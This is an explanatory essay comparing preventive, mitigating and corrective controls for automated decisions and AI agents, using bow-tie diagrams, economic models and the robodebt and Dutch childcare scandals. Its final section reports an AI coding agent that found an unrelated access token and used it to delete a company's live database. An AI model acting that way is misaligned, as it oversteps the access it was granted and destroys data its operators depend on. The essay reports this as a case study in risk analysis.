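# Preventing harm from automated AI decisions versus correcting it afterwards

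## What are preventive, mitigating and corrective controls?

Organisations now let computer systems do things that people used to do, such as refusing a benefit, approving a loan, paying a refund or changing a customer's record. An automated decision is a decision with real effects that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through other software. Some of these decisions and actions are wrong. An organisation can check them before they take effect, or let them go ahead and repair the damage from any that turn out wrong. It can also do both, and add measures that limit the damage in the meantime. Risk managers call all of these measures controls, and much of their vocabulary is older than current AI systems.

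Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent reads a message, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy, and then replies, pays a refund, or closes the account of someone it takes for a fraudster. To pay a refund, it sends a tool call, which is a structured request to run one function, containing the order number and the amount. The payment software carries out the request, and no one at the shop has to see it. The agent can make mundane mistakes, such as paying the same refund twice. It can also close the account of an honest customer who had $300 in gift cards on it.

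### Risk, control and what is left over

The International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk, ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and a control as any measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk". The newer standard for organisations that build or use AI, ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), shortens the definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty" and keeps the same definition of control. Both standards note that controls may not always have the intended effect. A check that doesn't work therefore still counts as a control, so a long list of controls is weak evidence of safety.

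ISO's *Risk management* (2026), the draft of a third edition, went to a committee ballot in January 2026. Its American counterpart, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is also under revision, so the wording of both may change.

ISO's options for treating a risk include changing its likelihood, changing its consequences, and not starting the activity. The risk that remains after treatment is the residual risk (ISO 31000 uses "remaining risk"). The organisation should document it, keep it under review and, if it is unacceptable, treat it again.

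Suppose the shop's agent pays 10,000 refunds a month, gets 1 in 100 wrong, and loses the shop $80 on average each time. The expected loss is 100 × $80, or $8,000 a month. A check that stops 70 of the 100 wrong payments reduces the likelihood of a loss and brings the expected loss down to $2,400. A limit on refund size that halves the average wrong payment reduces the consequences and brings it down to $1,200. If the shop then recovers a quarter of the money, the residual risk is $900 a month. This calculation leaves out the harm to honest customers whose refunds the check stopped and to customers whose accounts were wrongly closed. The harm from closed accounts is much harder to express in dollars.

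### Four kinds of control

Controls differ in when they act. A preventive control stops a wrong action before it takes effect. For example, the shop's payment software might reject any refund larger than the price of the order. Some preventive controls, called pre-action checks, examine one proposed action at a time and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. A pre-action check can fail by allowing a wrong refund, which is called a miss, or by stopping a proper one, which is called a false block.

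Detective controls reveal a wrong action while it is happening or afterwards. For example, the shop could run a daily report of customers with more than three refunds in a month. The report doesn't repair anything, so it helps only if somebody acts on it. It matters most for errors that nobody complains about. A refund to a customer with no right to it is a silent failure, meaning a wrong action that appears to succeed, because only the customer knows about it and has every reason to keep quiet. A customer whose account is wrongly closed, however, will write in if the shop has left a way to do so.

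A mitigating control limits the harm of a wrong action that gets through, and the organisation has to set it up in advance. The shop could cap the total the agent may pay out in an hour. It could also change the "close account" function to suspend the account for 30 days and keep the data.

Corrective controls repair harm that has already happened. Sometimes the shop can do this by rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state. Where nothing can erase the original action, the shop needs a compensating action that offsets it, such as a payment to the customer it locked out. Correction depends on logs, old versions and backups that were made before the mistake. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that a file deleted from a disk with no backup is gone, and that a recipient cannot unread an email.

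*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, instead divides controls into preventative, detective and corrective measures, with no separate class for mitigation. More confusingly, "corrective action" in ISO/IEC's AI standard means removing the cause of a failure so that it does not recur. This includes fixing a bug but not repaying the customers it affected, so a company can truthfully report that it has taken corrective action without having repaid anyone.

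### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers draw prevention and mitigation in one diagram shaped like a bow tie. A widely used guide to these diagrams comes from the American Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute in London. The knot in the middle is the "top event", the moment when people lose control of something dangerous. The threats that could lead to it are on the left, and the consequences that could follow are on the right. Barriers sit on the lines that connect the threats and consequences to the knot. For a fuel tank, the top event might be fuel escaping, and one threat is overfilling. A sensor that shuts off the flow is a barrier on the left. The containment wall around the tank is a barrier on the right, since it keeps spilled fuel from spreading.

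The refund agent fits the same drawing:

| Part of the bow tie | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent's power to pay out money and close accounts |
| Threats, on the left | A customer lies about a missing parcel; the agent misreads the policy; a message contains hidden instructions to the agent; the order database is out of date |
| Preventive controls, on the left | The payment software rejects a second refund on the same order; a person approves every refund over $200 and every closure |
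| Event in the middle | A wrong refund leaves the shop, or an honest customer loses an account |
| Mitigating controls, on the right | An hourly cap on total refunds; closure that only suspends; a switch that cuts the agent off from the payment software |
| Corrective controls, on the right | Reclaiming the money; reopening the account; compensating the customer |
| Consequences, on the far right | Lost money; a customer without access to purchases; fraudsters who pass the trick on |

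Strictly speaking, the shop needs two diagrams, because wrong refunds and wrong closures have different causes. The traditional bow tie also has no separate place for correction. CCPS gives "recovery measure" as another name for a mitigation barrier, so limiting harm and repairing it share the right-hand side. It is worth separating them for automated decisions, because a cap on payouts works even if nobody notices the mistake, while repair usually starts only after someone has noticed it.

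Chemical engineers have strict criteria for what counts as a barrier on the diagram. For CCPS, a prevention barrier must be able to stop a threat completely on its own, whereas a mitigation barrier need only reduce the consequences. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, add that every barrier must be effective, independent of the others and open to audit. An active barrier must also detect a problem, decide what to do and act, so an alert that no one answers meets only one of these three requirements. Staff training is not a barrier either, though it helps keep barriers working. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed barriers on the left and 32 on the right, and warn that such numbers give managers a false sense of security. Under their rules, a threat typically has between one and five barriers.

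These rules would shorten many lists of AI controls. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI-agent products, seven of whom worked on customer support. Each developer drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. Fourteen described steps that validate the agent's work, often using a second AI model. Eight restricted the agent's tools or how it could use them, and seven had users confirm, approve or revise what the agent did. Some made the agent's actions reversible. The counts reflect what developers mentioned in hour-long interviews at one company, so they show which controls are in use but not how well they work. The developers themselves had no reliable ways to find out how well the controls worked.

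The developers typically wrote an agent's rules into its prompt, the text instructions that a language model receives. One developer told Lee and colleagues that such rules are not really constraints because an agent can break them. The CCPS test leads to the same conclusion. An instruction never to refund more than the order price may well make wrong refunds rarer, but unlike the same limit in the payment software, it cannot stop one on its own.

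### Three moments for prevention

Prevention can happen before launch, before each action, or in the gap between an action and its effects.

Before launch, the organisation decides what the system may do and tests it. The shop could choose not to give its agent the function that closes accounts. Testing can also expose faults that would otherwise affect every case. Caetano and colleagues retell the story of a 1990s system that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, to help decide whom to admit to hospital. It rated patients with a history of asthma as low risk. Doctors realised this was because hospitals had always admitted such patients at once and watched them closely, so fewer of them died. If used for triage, the system might have sent them home. People caught the error by inspecting how the system rated patients in general, before it had decided about anyone.

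A pre-action check runs later, using the facts of the case. For example, it can flag a $900 refund on a $90 order. It adds a delay or a computation to every action, including the great majority that are fine. The law also requires specific safeguards for some automated decisions about people.

The last opportunity to prevent harm comes after the decision but before it affects anyone. The shop can hold refunds for an hour before releasing the money, or give customers a week's notice of a closure. Unlike the earlier controls, notice lets the affected person point out the mistake, but it works badly if silence counts as agreement. In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated system, later known as "robodebt", to recover welfare overpayments. The system compared tax and welfare records and triggered a letter to the recipient wherever they seemed not to match. If the recipient did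 not respond, the government raised a debt. Caetano and colleagues recount that this was unlawful because a mismatch alone did not establish that the recipient owed anything.

### The same device on either side

Whether the one-hour hold is preventive or mitigating depends on the event in the middle of the bow tie. The organisation chooses that event itself, as *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) explains in a review of techniques for developers of very general AI. The hold is mitigating if the event is "the agent orders a wrong refund", because it comes afterwards, but preventive if the event is "the money leaves the shop", because it comes before.

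Human oversight can also be either preventive or mitigating, depending on the central event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a bow tie whose central event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent, and it puts "human-in-the-loop oversight" on the right, among the mitigating barriers. The shop would put a manager who approves large refunds on the left, among the preventive barriers, which is equally valid. Engineers can also link bow ties in a chain. In *ReSonAte* (2021), a method for assessing the risks of autonomous systems while they run, a consequence in one part of a diagram can be the threat or central event in the next.

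The choice of event matters because anyone can turn mitigation into prevention by defining the event one step later. Comparing success rates for the two means little unless both use the same event. For automated decisions, it is sensible to define the event as the moment the action takes effect, such as when the money leaves or the customer can no longer log in. By that definition, the hold is preventive.

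### What automation changes

Most organisations already had controls for decisions made by their staff. Caetano and colleagues describe a process in which the board sets a strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules to customers, using their own discretion where the rules are unclear or don't cover a case. Automation replaces the front-line staff with a team of developers and the system they build, which creates two kinds of gap.

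"Control gaps" concern management's power to delegate and instruct, a narrower sense of "control" than ISO's. Managers are not used to stating goals as precisely as a machine needs, and the developers who receive the instructions may not know the business. Automation also removes front-line discretion. A bank manager who sees an absurd income on a loan form will ask the applicant about it, but an automated system will check for one only if someone has built in that check. "Monitoring gaps" concern what managers and the board can find out. The rules a system has learned from data may be in a form nobody can read, and the system may keep no record of its reasons that an auditor could follow.

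Scale makes both gaps worse. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy gets only their own cases wrong, but a fault in an automated system can affect every customer at once. Robodebt treated one recipient after another as if they had earned their yearly income evenly across the year, which is often false. Previously, a person reviewed a subset of the mismatches and gathered more evidence before deciding that there was a debt. The government eventually agreed to repay more than A$750 million and to cancel over A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts. The guide also cites an Australian banking inquiry, which found that errors in automated lending systems had persisted for long periods without an accountable person noticing or correcting them. The guide suggests that a purely human system might have caught these errors sooner. This is plausible, but nobody compared the two, and the guide acknowledges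 that human decisions are also often biased and inconsistent.

The account dates from 2022 and mainly concerns systems that learn a scoring rule from past data. Its claim that "all discretion is lost" is too strong for an agent built on a language model, which can read a refund policy in plain English and work out a response to a case the policy doesn't cover. Such an agent restores discretion to the shop, but in a form its managers have little experience supervising. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers, of whom 8 worried about agents violating their policies, 8 about behaviour they could not reproduce, and 16 about actions they could not explain or trace.

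Any plan that relies on people stepping in afterwards may also be too slow. At a workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the American standards institute, some of the more than 400 participants warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

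## Why is prevention argued to be more effective than correction?

People who favour checking automated actions before they take effect give five main reasons. Some harms cannot be reversed. Nobody corrects a failure that goes unnoticed. Automated systems repeat errors faster than people notice them. The people harmed often lack the means to seek redress, and organisations have little incentive to look for errors that benefit them. Software engineers often add that errors found late cost many times more to fix than errors found early.

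These are all weaknesses of correction. Prevention works better only if its checks stop wrong actions without also stopping too many proper ones. If the online shop's check lets through nine in ten wrongful account closures, it does little good, however hard the closures are to undo. Whether real checks do better is an empirical question.

### Harm that cannot be reversed

One argument for prevention is that some harms can't be fully restored, reversed or compensated for. If an automated system wrongly stops someone's benefit and they lose their home, or wrongly refuses them treatment and their illness gets worse, a later payment doesn't give back what they lost. On this view, an organisation can deal with such harms only by acting before they happen.

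The first premise needs to be more precise, because in one sense every loss is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein suggests that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean either that the loss differs in kind from anything that could replace it, as when a species dies out, or that a step taken now removes choices that will be valuable once people know more.

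Whether money can repair a loss matters a great deal for decisions about people. Economic theories of insurance began with goods that have a market price. Cook and Graham extended them to irreplaceable goods, which have no perfect substitute on the market. Health is the standard example. If a shop wrongly keeps a customer's $50, returning it with interest almost fully repairs the loss, but no sum can do the same for a year of bad health. The argument for prevention is therefore strong when a decision can cause irreplaceable losses and weak when money can repair the harm, so an organisation has to sort its decisions by the losses they can cause before relying on it.

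Irreversibility counts against slow checks as well as wrong actions, because delay can be irreversible too. Sunstein notes that postponing an oil project for five years means the oil is unavailable when it otherwise would have been. Likewise, a check that delays a proper emergency payment by a week does harm that nobody can undo.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Two economics papers formalized the idea that irreversible steps destroy valuable choices, both for decisions about land: Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry showed that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

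Suppose the shop's agent flags an account that has an 80% chance of belonging to a fraudster. Closing a fraudster's account saves $20 this week and $100 after that. Closing an honest customer's account permanently erases $300 in gift cards. By next week the shop will have confirmed the customer's identity and will know whether they are a fraudster.

| What the shop does | If a fraudster (80%) | If an honest customer (20%) | Average result |
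|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the account for good now | +$120 | −$300 | +$36 |
| Leaves it open for a week, then decides | +$100 | $0 | +$80 |
| Suspends it for a week, then decides | +$120 | −$10 | +$94 |

Closing the account now is worth 0.8 × $120 − 0.2 × $300, or $36. That beats doing nothing, so a shop that compares only those two options will close it. Waiting is worth $80, because next week the shop will close the account only if it belongs to a fraudster.

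*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing, to isolate the value of learning. If the shop waited but learned nothing, it would still close the account next week, for an average gain of $20 (0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300). Learning raises the value of waiting to $80, because the shop avoids the $300 loss in one case out of five. The $60 difference is the option value. Waiting also lets through an average of $16 in fraud this week, so the net gain over closing at once is $44.

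In general, if A and B are the later results of the two choices and both depend on some unknown fact, the option value is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E means the average over everything the fact might turn out to be. Fisher proves that this is never negative. Someone who chooses after learning the fact can always make the choice they would have made without it, and sometimes they can make a better one. The value comes only from learning something and still being free to act on it. If a manager approves closures without looking at them, the shop pays the $16 and gets nothing for it.

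The last row of the table counts against using this argument to support checking first. Suspending the account immediately stops the fraud, but it inconveniences an honest customer for a week. That inconvenience doesn't need an exact price, because suspension is better than waiting at any figure below $80.

 

The theory therefore supports keeping actions reversible, and checking first is only one way to do that.

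Waiting can also be the wrong choice. If a fraudster could steal $100 this week instead of $20, closing the account immediately would be worth $100 on average, while leaving it open would still be worth $80. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes the same problem for climate policy. Delay avoids unrecoverable spending, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible.

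The general theory has exceptions. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, explains that the result can fail when today's action changes the size of tomorrow's risk. In some climate models, the prospect of better information justifies higher emissions now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption now for consumption later. The size of the effect also varies. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, cited in the OECD chapter, option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

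### Errors that nobody notices

Correction can start only after someone notices an error. A silent failure looks like a success, so even the best backups go unused. Althoubi (2026) makes this argument in *Look Before You Leap* about AI agents that run commands and edit code.

Althoubi sorts an agent's actions by outcome. In a success, the action has its intended effect. In a clean failure, the software refuses the action or the action doesn't apply, and the agent gets a message that it can respond to. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and no error message appears. Suppose an agent tells the software to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but someone has added a line near the top since the agent last read it. The software overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. If the agent had instead quoted the text it wanted to replace, a failed match would have produced an error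 message. In Althoubi's experiments, how the agent specified an edit had a very large effect on silent failures.

Althoubi argues that checks after the event can miss errors. A software test passes if it doesn't cover the damaged part, a second AI model may miss a subtle mistake, and a person cannot audit every action of a fast agent. A check before the action can block anything it cannot verify. It will also block some proper actions, but the agent can try again, so Althoubi considers the trade-off worthwhile.

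That seems right for code edits. It's less clear for decisions about people, because someone waiting for a benefit payment may be harmed by a false block and have no way to try again. Althoubi's checks also deliberately test only whether the software can carry out an action as written, not whether the action is a good idea. A correctly formatted refund to the wrong customer would pass without any warning.

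An organisation can also find silent errors afterwards by auditing a random sample of decisions. Suppose, as before, that 1 in 100 of the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds is wrong, and an auditor checks 200 refunds at random. The sample has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of containing at least one wrong refund. If the auditor recognises the error, the shop learns that it has a problem, but it still has to find the wrong refunds outside the sample, about 98 on average. Silent failure is therefore a decisive argument against waiting for complaints or error messages, but a much weaker one against correcting errors afterwards if the organisation actively looks for them.

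### Errors that multiply

Automated systems act quickly, and a single fault can affect every similar case. The argument for prevention is that by the time people notice the fault, it has caused too many errors to repair, so organisations should stop the errors before they happen.

The number of wrong actions is roughly

actions per day × share that are wrong × days until someone stops them.

Suppose the shop changes its refund policy and the agent misreads the new version, getting 1 refund in 10 wrong. At about 330 refunds a day, that is 33 mistakes a day, or about 460 if nobody notices for two weeks. A pre-action check reduces the share of refunds that are wrong, a cap reduces the number of refunds per day, and a good alarm reduces the number of days the mistakes continue. Noticing the problem after one day instead of 14 would prevent as many wrong refunds as a check that caught 93% of them.

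So speed is a reason to act on any of the three numbers. It favours prevention in particular when a single action does serious harm or the system works so fast that even an automatic alarm comes too late.

If the shop's developers misread the policy in the same way as the agent, their check will allow all 460 wrong refunds. Testing the system before launch against cases worked out by someone other than the developers may be more useful than checking each action. Repetition can also make repair easier, because errors with a shared cause are easier to trace than scattered, unrelated ones. Once the shop has identified the misreading, it can search its records, if it kept them, for every refund that fits the pattern.

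### People who cannot complain and organisations that do not look

Correction often requires the person who was harmed to find out about the decision, realise that it was wrong, know where to object, and have the time and money to persist. If 70% of the people who reach each step complete it, only about 24% complete all four, and the people with the least time and money are likely to do worse. A check before the decision does not require them to do anything, so the argument is that prevention protects people whom correction would leave out.

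This is a good argument against correction that depends on complaints, but it doesn't apply when an organisation finds its own errors and repays people without being asked. It also applies to some preventive controls, such as the letters robodebt sent before raising debts.

According to the argument from incentives, an organisation might not look for errors that save it money. The shop wants to know when it has wrongly paid a refund, because it loses money. But it has little reason to search for wrongful refusals, which let it keep the money, so most of them will go uncorrected.

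But the same shop also has little reason to prevent wrongful refusals. A check that caught them would cost money to build and increase the amount the shop pays out. Weak incentives are therefore an argument for outside pressure, from a court, a regulator or bad publicity, and only indirectly for prevention. A regulator may find it easier to require a check than to make a company search its past decisions thoroughly, but the regulator would have to test whether the check works, since a company with no interest in the result could satisfy the rule with a bad check.

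### How much prevention is worth paying for

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which is spending that makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which is spending that makes it smaller. Courbage and colleagues give stronger locks as an example of the first and sprinklers as an example of the second, while good brakes do both. Economists often call both kinds "prevention", so one who recommends prevention may mean what risk managers call mitigation.

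Let x be the amount an organisation spends on making a loss less likely, and p(x) the probability that remains. Let y be the amount it spends in advance on making the loss smaller, and L(y) the loss that remains, including the cost of repairing it afterwards. Spending on backups or a quick way to reopen accounts belongs in y. In the simplest version, the organisation cares only about average cost, so it minimises

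p(x)L(y) + x + y.

More spending reduces p and L, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero, and then the derivative with respect to y, gives two conditions:

−p′(x)L(y) = 1

−p(x)L′(y) = 1

The organisation should spend on checks until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, and should do the same for mitigation. The return on checks depends on L(y), the loss from each wrong action. Better mitigation lowers L(y), so each wrong action that a check stops would have done less damage, and the return on checks falls. Better checks reduce p(x), the probability of a wrong action, so mitigation has fewer losses to reduce and its return falls too.

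An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. The shop again makes 100 wrong refunds a month at $80 each, and this monthly number stands in for p. Suppose that spending $x on checks reduces the number to 100/(1 + x/1,000), and spending $y on caps reduces the average loss to $80/(1 + y/1,000). The first $1,000 spent on checks then halves the number of wrong refunds, and the first $1,000 spent on caps halves the average loss.

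| Monthly spending | Wrong refunds | Average loss | Total cost, including controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $80 | $8,000 |
| $1,828 on checks, the best amount without caps | 35 | $80 | $4,657 |
| $1,000 on checks and $1,000 on caps | 50 | $40 | $4,000 |

Combining checks and caps is cheapest, even though it lets through more wrong refunds than spending on checks alone. The first dollar spent on checks saves about $8 if there are no caps, but about $2 if caps have already reduced the average loss to $20.

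The answer depends on prices. If halving the number of wrong refunds cost $4,000 and halving the average loss cost $2,000, the shop should spend $2,000 on caps and nothing on checks. The two conditions identify a minimum only if returns diminish quickly enough, meaning that p″L × pL″ is greater than (p′L′)². Otherwise, spending everything on one kind of control can be cheapest. The model therefore does not imply that prevention should always come first.

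Caution alone isn't a reason to favor prevention over correction. Courbage and colleagues report that, in the basic model, more risk-averse people always spend more on making losses smaller, but don't always spend more on making them less likely. Money spent on a preventive check is gone even if the loss happens anyway, which makes the worst outcome slightly worse. The finding about making losses smaller assumes that mitigation works when needed. If a backup might turn out to be unreadable, a more risk-averse person may spend less on it.

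The model also quantifies the problem of incentives. If the shop bears only a fraction s of each loss, it minimises s × p(x)L(y) + x + y. In the example above, when customers bear seven-eighths of the loss, the shop's cheapest choice is to spend nothing on checks or caps. Courbage and colleagues describe a related result by Kunreuther and Muermann (2008) for people whose risks can spread to one another. Each person's precautions also protect the others, so they all spend too little on precautions when they cannot coordinate.

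### Does an error cost more to fix later?

Many software engineers believe that an error becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. If true, this would be a simple financial reason to catch errors early. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced this belief and tested it.

Nearly every citation Menzies and colleagues found led back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported in 1976 that fixes cost more the later they are made and charted the increase in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His data came from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s. The chart showed the cost of a fix rising a hundredfold in large projects even before the software reached its users, but much less in small ones. Menzies and colleagues also examined a 2004 report on NASA projects by Stecklein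 and colleagues, which listed nine pieces of supporting evidence. Only Boehm's book rested on real project data, and four of the other entries were made-up examples.

Menzies and colleagues ran their own test on records from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each error entered the project, when someone removed it, and how long the work took. The median time to fix an error in the requirements, the description of what the software should do, was 13 minutes at the first review and 24 minutes in system testing, near the end. For coding errors, the median rose from 10 minutes at the first review to 16 in final testing with users. Almost none of these differences were statistically significant. The exception was planning errors, which took three times as long to fix in early testing as in a requirements review.

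This is good evidence that a hundredfold rise in cost is not universal, but weaker evidence about any particular project. All 171 teams used one disciplined development method, which the employer of two of the researchers had created and promoted. Most of the projects were small or medium-sized, and the analysis did not separate serious errors from trivial ones. The data also cover only work done before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies found steep rises before delivery too, so the effect should have shown up. That is a fair reply, but it does not address what happens to costs once customers depend on the software. They cite an industry workshop where participants from IBM and Toshiba said that, on large projects, fixing errors after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as fixing them early, though the participants did not publish their data.

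The more important limit, for harm to people, is that the researchers measured developers' working time. Fixing a program is a separate job from putting right what it did. The shop's developers might need the same 13 minutes to correct a faulty refund rule before launch or six months after it. But if the rule produced 100 wrong refunds a month, after six months the shop would have 600 customers to trace, and some might no longer use the email address it has on file.

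## How much of the harm can be undone afterwards?

Once a wrong decision has taken effect, someone has to find the people it harmed, work out what each lost and put it right. Governments in Australia and the Netherlands have spent years trying to do this after wrongly demanding money from people on benefits. They have paid out large sums, mostly years late, but money can't restore some of what people lost. When an AI agent wrecks a database, the repair can take minutes, but only if there is a backup the agent didn't also destroy.

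### Robodebt

Robodebt's central error was to average income over the year. Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total from each employer.

A student who worked full time for six months at A$2,000 a fortnight, then spent six months on benefits with no earnings, would have earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would therefore count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, even though every report the student made was accurate.

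Officers no longer gathered evidence, so recipients had to disprove the average themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The system used no machine learning, and a spreadsheet could have done the calculations. Automation mattered because it removed the limit on the number of cases. The government had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak the new system started about 20,000 a week.

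Officials had several chances to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission into it, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the launch, that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside individual debts for the same reason, and the government neither challenged those rulings nor changed the system. In 2018 a law firm sent draft advice that the method was unlawful, which the department left as a draft. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised this way against one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful.

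Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more. The government had already collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 people. It agreed to return this money and drop the remaining claims. Refunds began in July 2020, so someone who paid in mid-2016 waited four years. The settlement also included A$112 million in compensation, an average of about A$294 for each person who had paid, before legal costs.

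The case then reopened because of evidence that emerged at the Royal Commission. In September 2025, a decade after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$60 million to distribute it. Shared equally among all 433,000 people, the compensation would be about A$1,100 each. Before this second settlement, the Royal Commission had estimated that the scheme, which was meant to save billions, had cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

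Refunding the money was easier than making up for other losses, because the government had a record of every payment it had taken. Nobody had a record of the rent people missed or the cars they sold to pay debts they did not owe. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for money.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

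Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to show afterwards that they were entitled to it. The tax office read the law strictly, so a parent who could not prove they had paid all of their own contribution lost the benefit for the whole year. If a family received €10,000 and should have paid €1,000 itself, but could prove only €900 of that, the tax office demanded the full €10,000 back. It also refused payment plans to many parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence.

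AI played a smaller part in this than the scandal's reputation suggests. From 2013 the tax office used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score. The highest-scoring applications went for review to staff, who could not see why the model had picked them. The model considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the country's data protection authority condemned in 2020 as unlawful and discriminatory. But officials and judges were responsible for the all-or-nothing rule, and many families came under suspicion through ordinary fraud investigations. In 2014, for example, officials who suspected fraud at one childminding agency stopped the payments of about 300 families who used it.

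Nobody had to check whether the demand was in proportion to the mistake. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of those 300 families in 2017, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, by which time parents had faced such demands for more than a decade.

A few weeks before it resigned over the affair in January 2021, the cabinet promised every victim at least €30,000, whatever they had lost, so that they would get some money before anyone calculated their damages. Nearly 70,000 parents applied for redress, and the government recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Parents with larger losses needed an individual assessment, and many were still waiting for one in 2024, ten years after the raid on the childminding agency's customers.

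A flat payment gets money to people sooner, but it also gives everyone with a possible claim a good reason to apply, and staff must examine all those claims before they can get to the hardest cases. The government's first budget for redress, in March 2020, was €500 million. By 2023 the expected cost had passed €5 billion. That is more than €100,000 per recognised parent, although the total also covers payments to their children, help with other debts and a great deal of administration.

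Parents lost homes, jobs and relationships while they tried to repay debts of tens of thousands of euros. It is less clear whether the scandal also led to parents losing custody of their children. Statistics Netherlands counted about 2,000 children of victims whom the authorities had placed outside the home, but its comparison with similar families did not find that the scandal had made such measures more common overall. Where a wrongful debt did help to break up a family, the time they spent apart cannot be restored.

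Both cases are better evidence about late correction than about correction in general. Each government resisted for years after people inside or outside it had identified the error, and the cost of repayment grew. If Australia had corrected the error after the first tribunal rulings in 2017, it would have had far fewer people to repay.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.

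The agent needed permission to delete the volume, so it searched and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletion. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway. The volume turned out to hold the live customer database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

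Crane noticed the failure quickly and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored the most recent backup it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms piece together bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

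Crane wrote that account before the recovery, and it has shaped how people remember the incident. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and credited its chief executive, Jake Cooper, with getting it back within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed the restoration to ABC News on the Wednesday and also said it took 30 minutes, counting from when he and Crane connected.

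The evidence best supports a complete or nearly complete recovery, though only Railway, the host, has explicitly said that nothing was missing. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) was slightly more cautious and called the restoration apparently full. Crane confirmed the recovery but gave no amount in those announcements. The three-month gap in the first post is therefore out of date.

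PocketOS recovered from a backup it had not arranged. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site in case of events such as a data-centre fire, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through the route the agent used.

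Another Railway customer, nouvic (2026), reported in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance* losing a database with more than 200 users around 27 April. The customer had not set up backups and asked whether Railway had any copies. The reply on Railway's support forum was that the company does not offer "infrastructure-level snapshots". This may have described only what customers can order, not what engineers can retrieve in an emergency. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Railway keeping a disaster backup for every customer, and it would be unwise to base a recovery plan on the PocketOS result.

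Some harm also remains after a complete restoration. The technical repair took half an hour, but the rental firms spent most of a weekend without reliable records, and recovering the data could not undo Saturday's disruption. Any bookings they entered into the three-month-old copy would then have to be merged with the recovered data.

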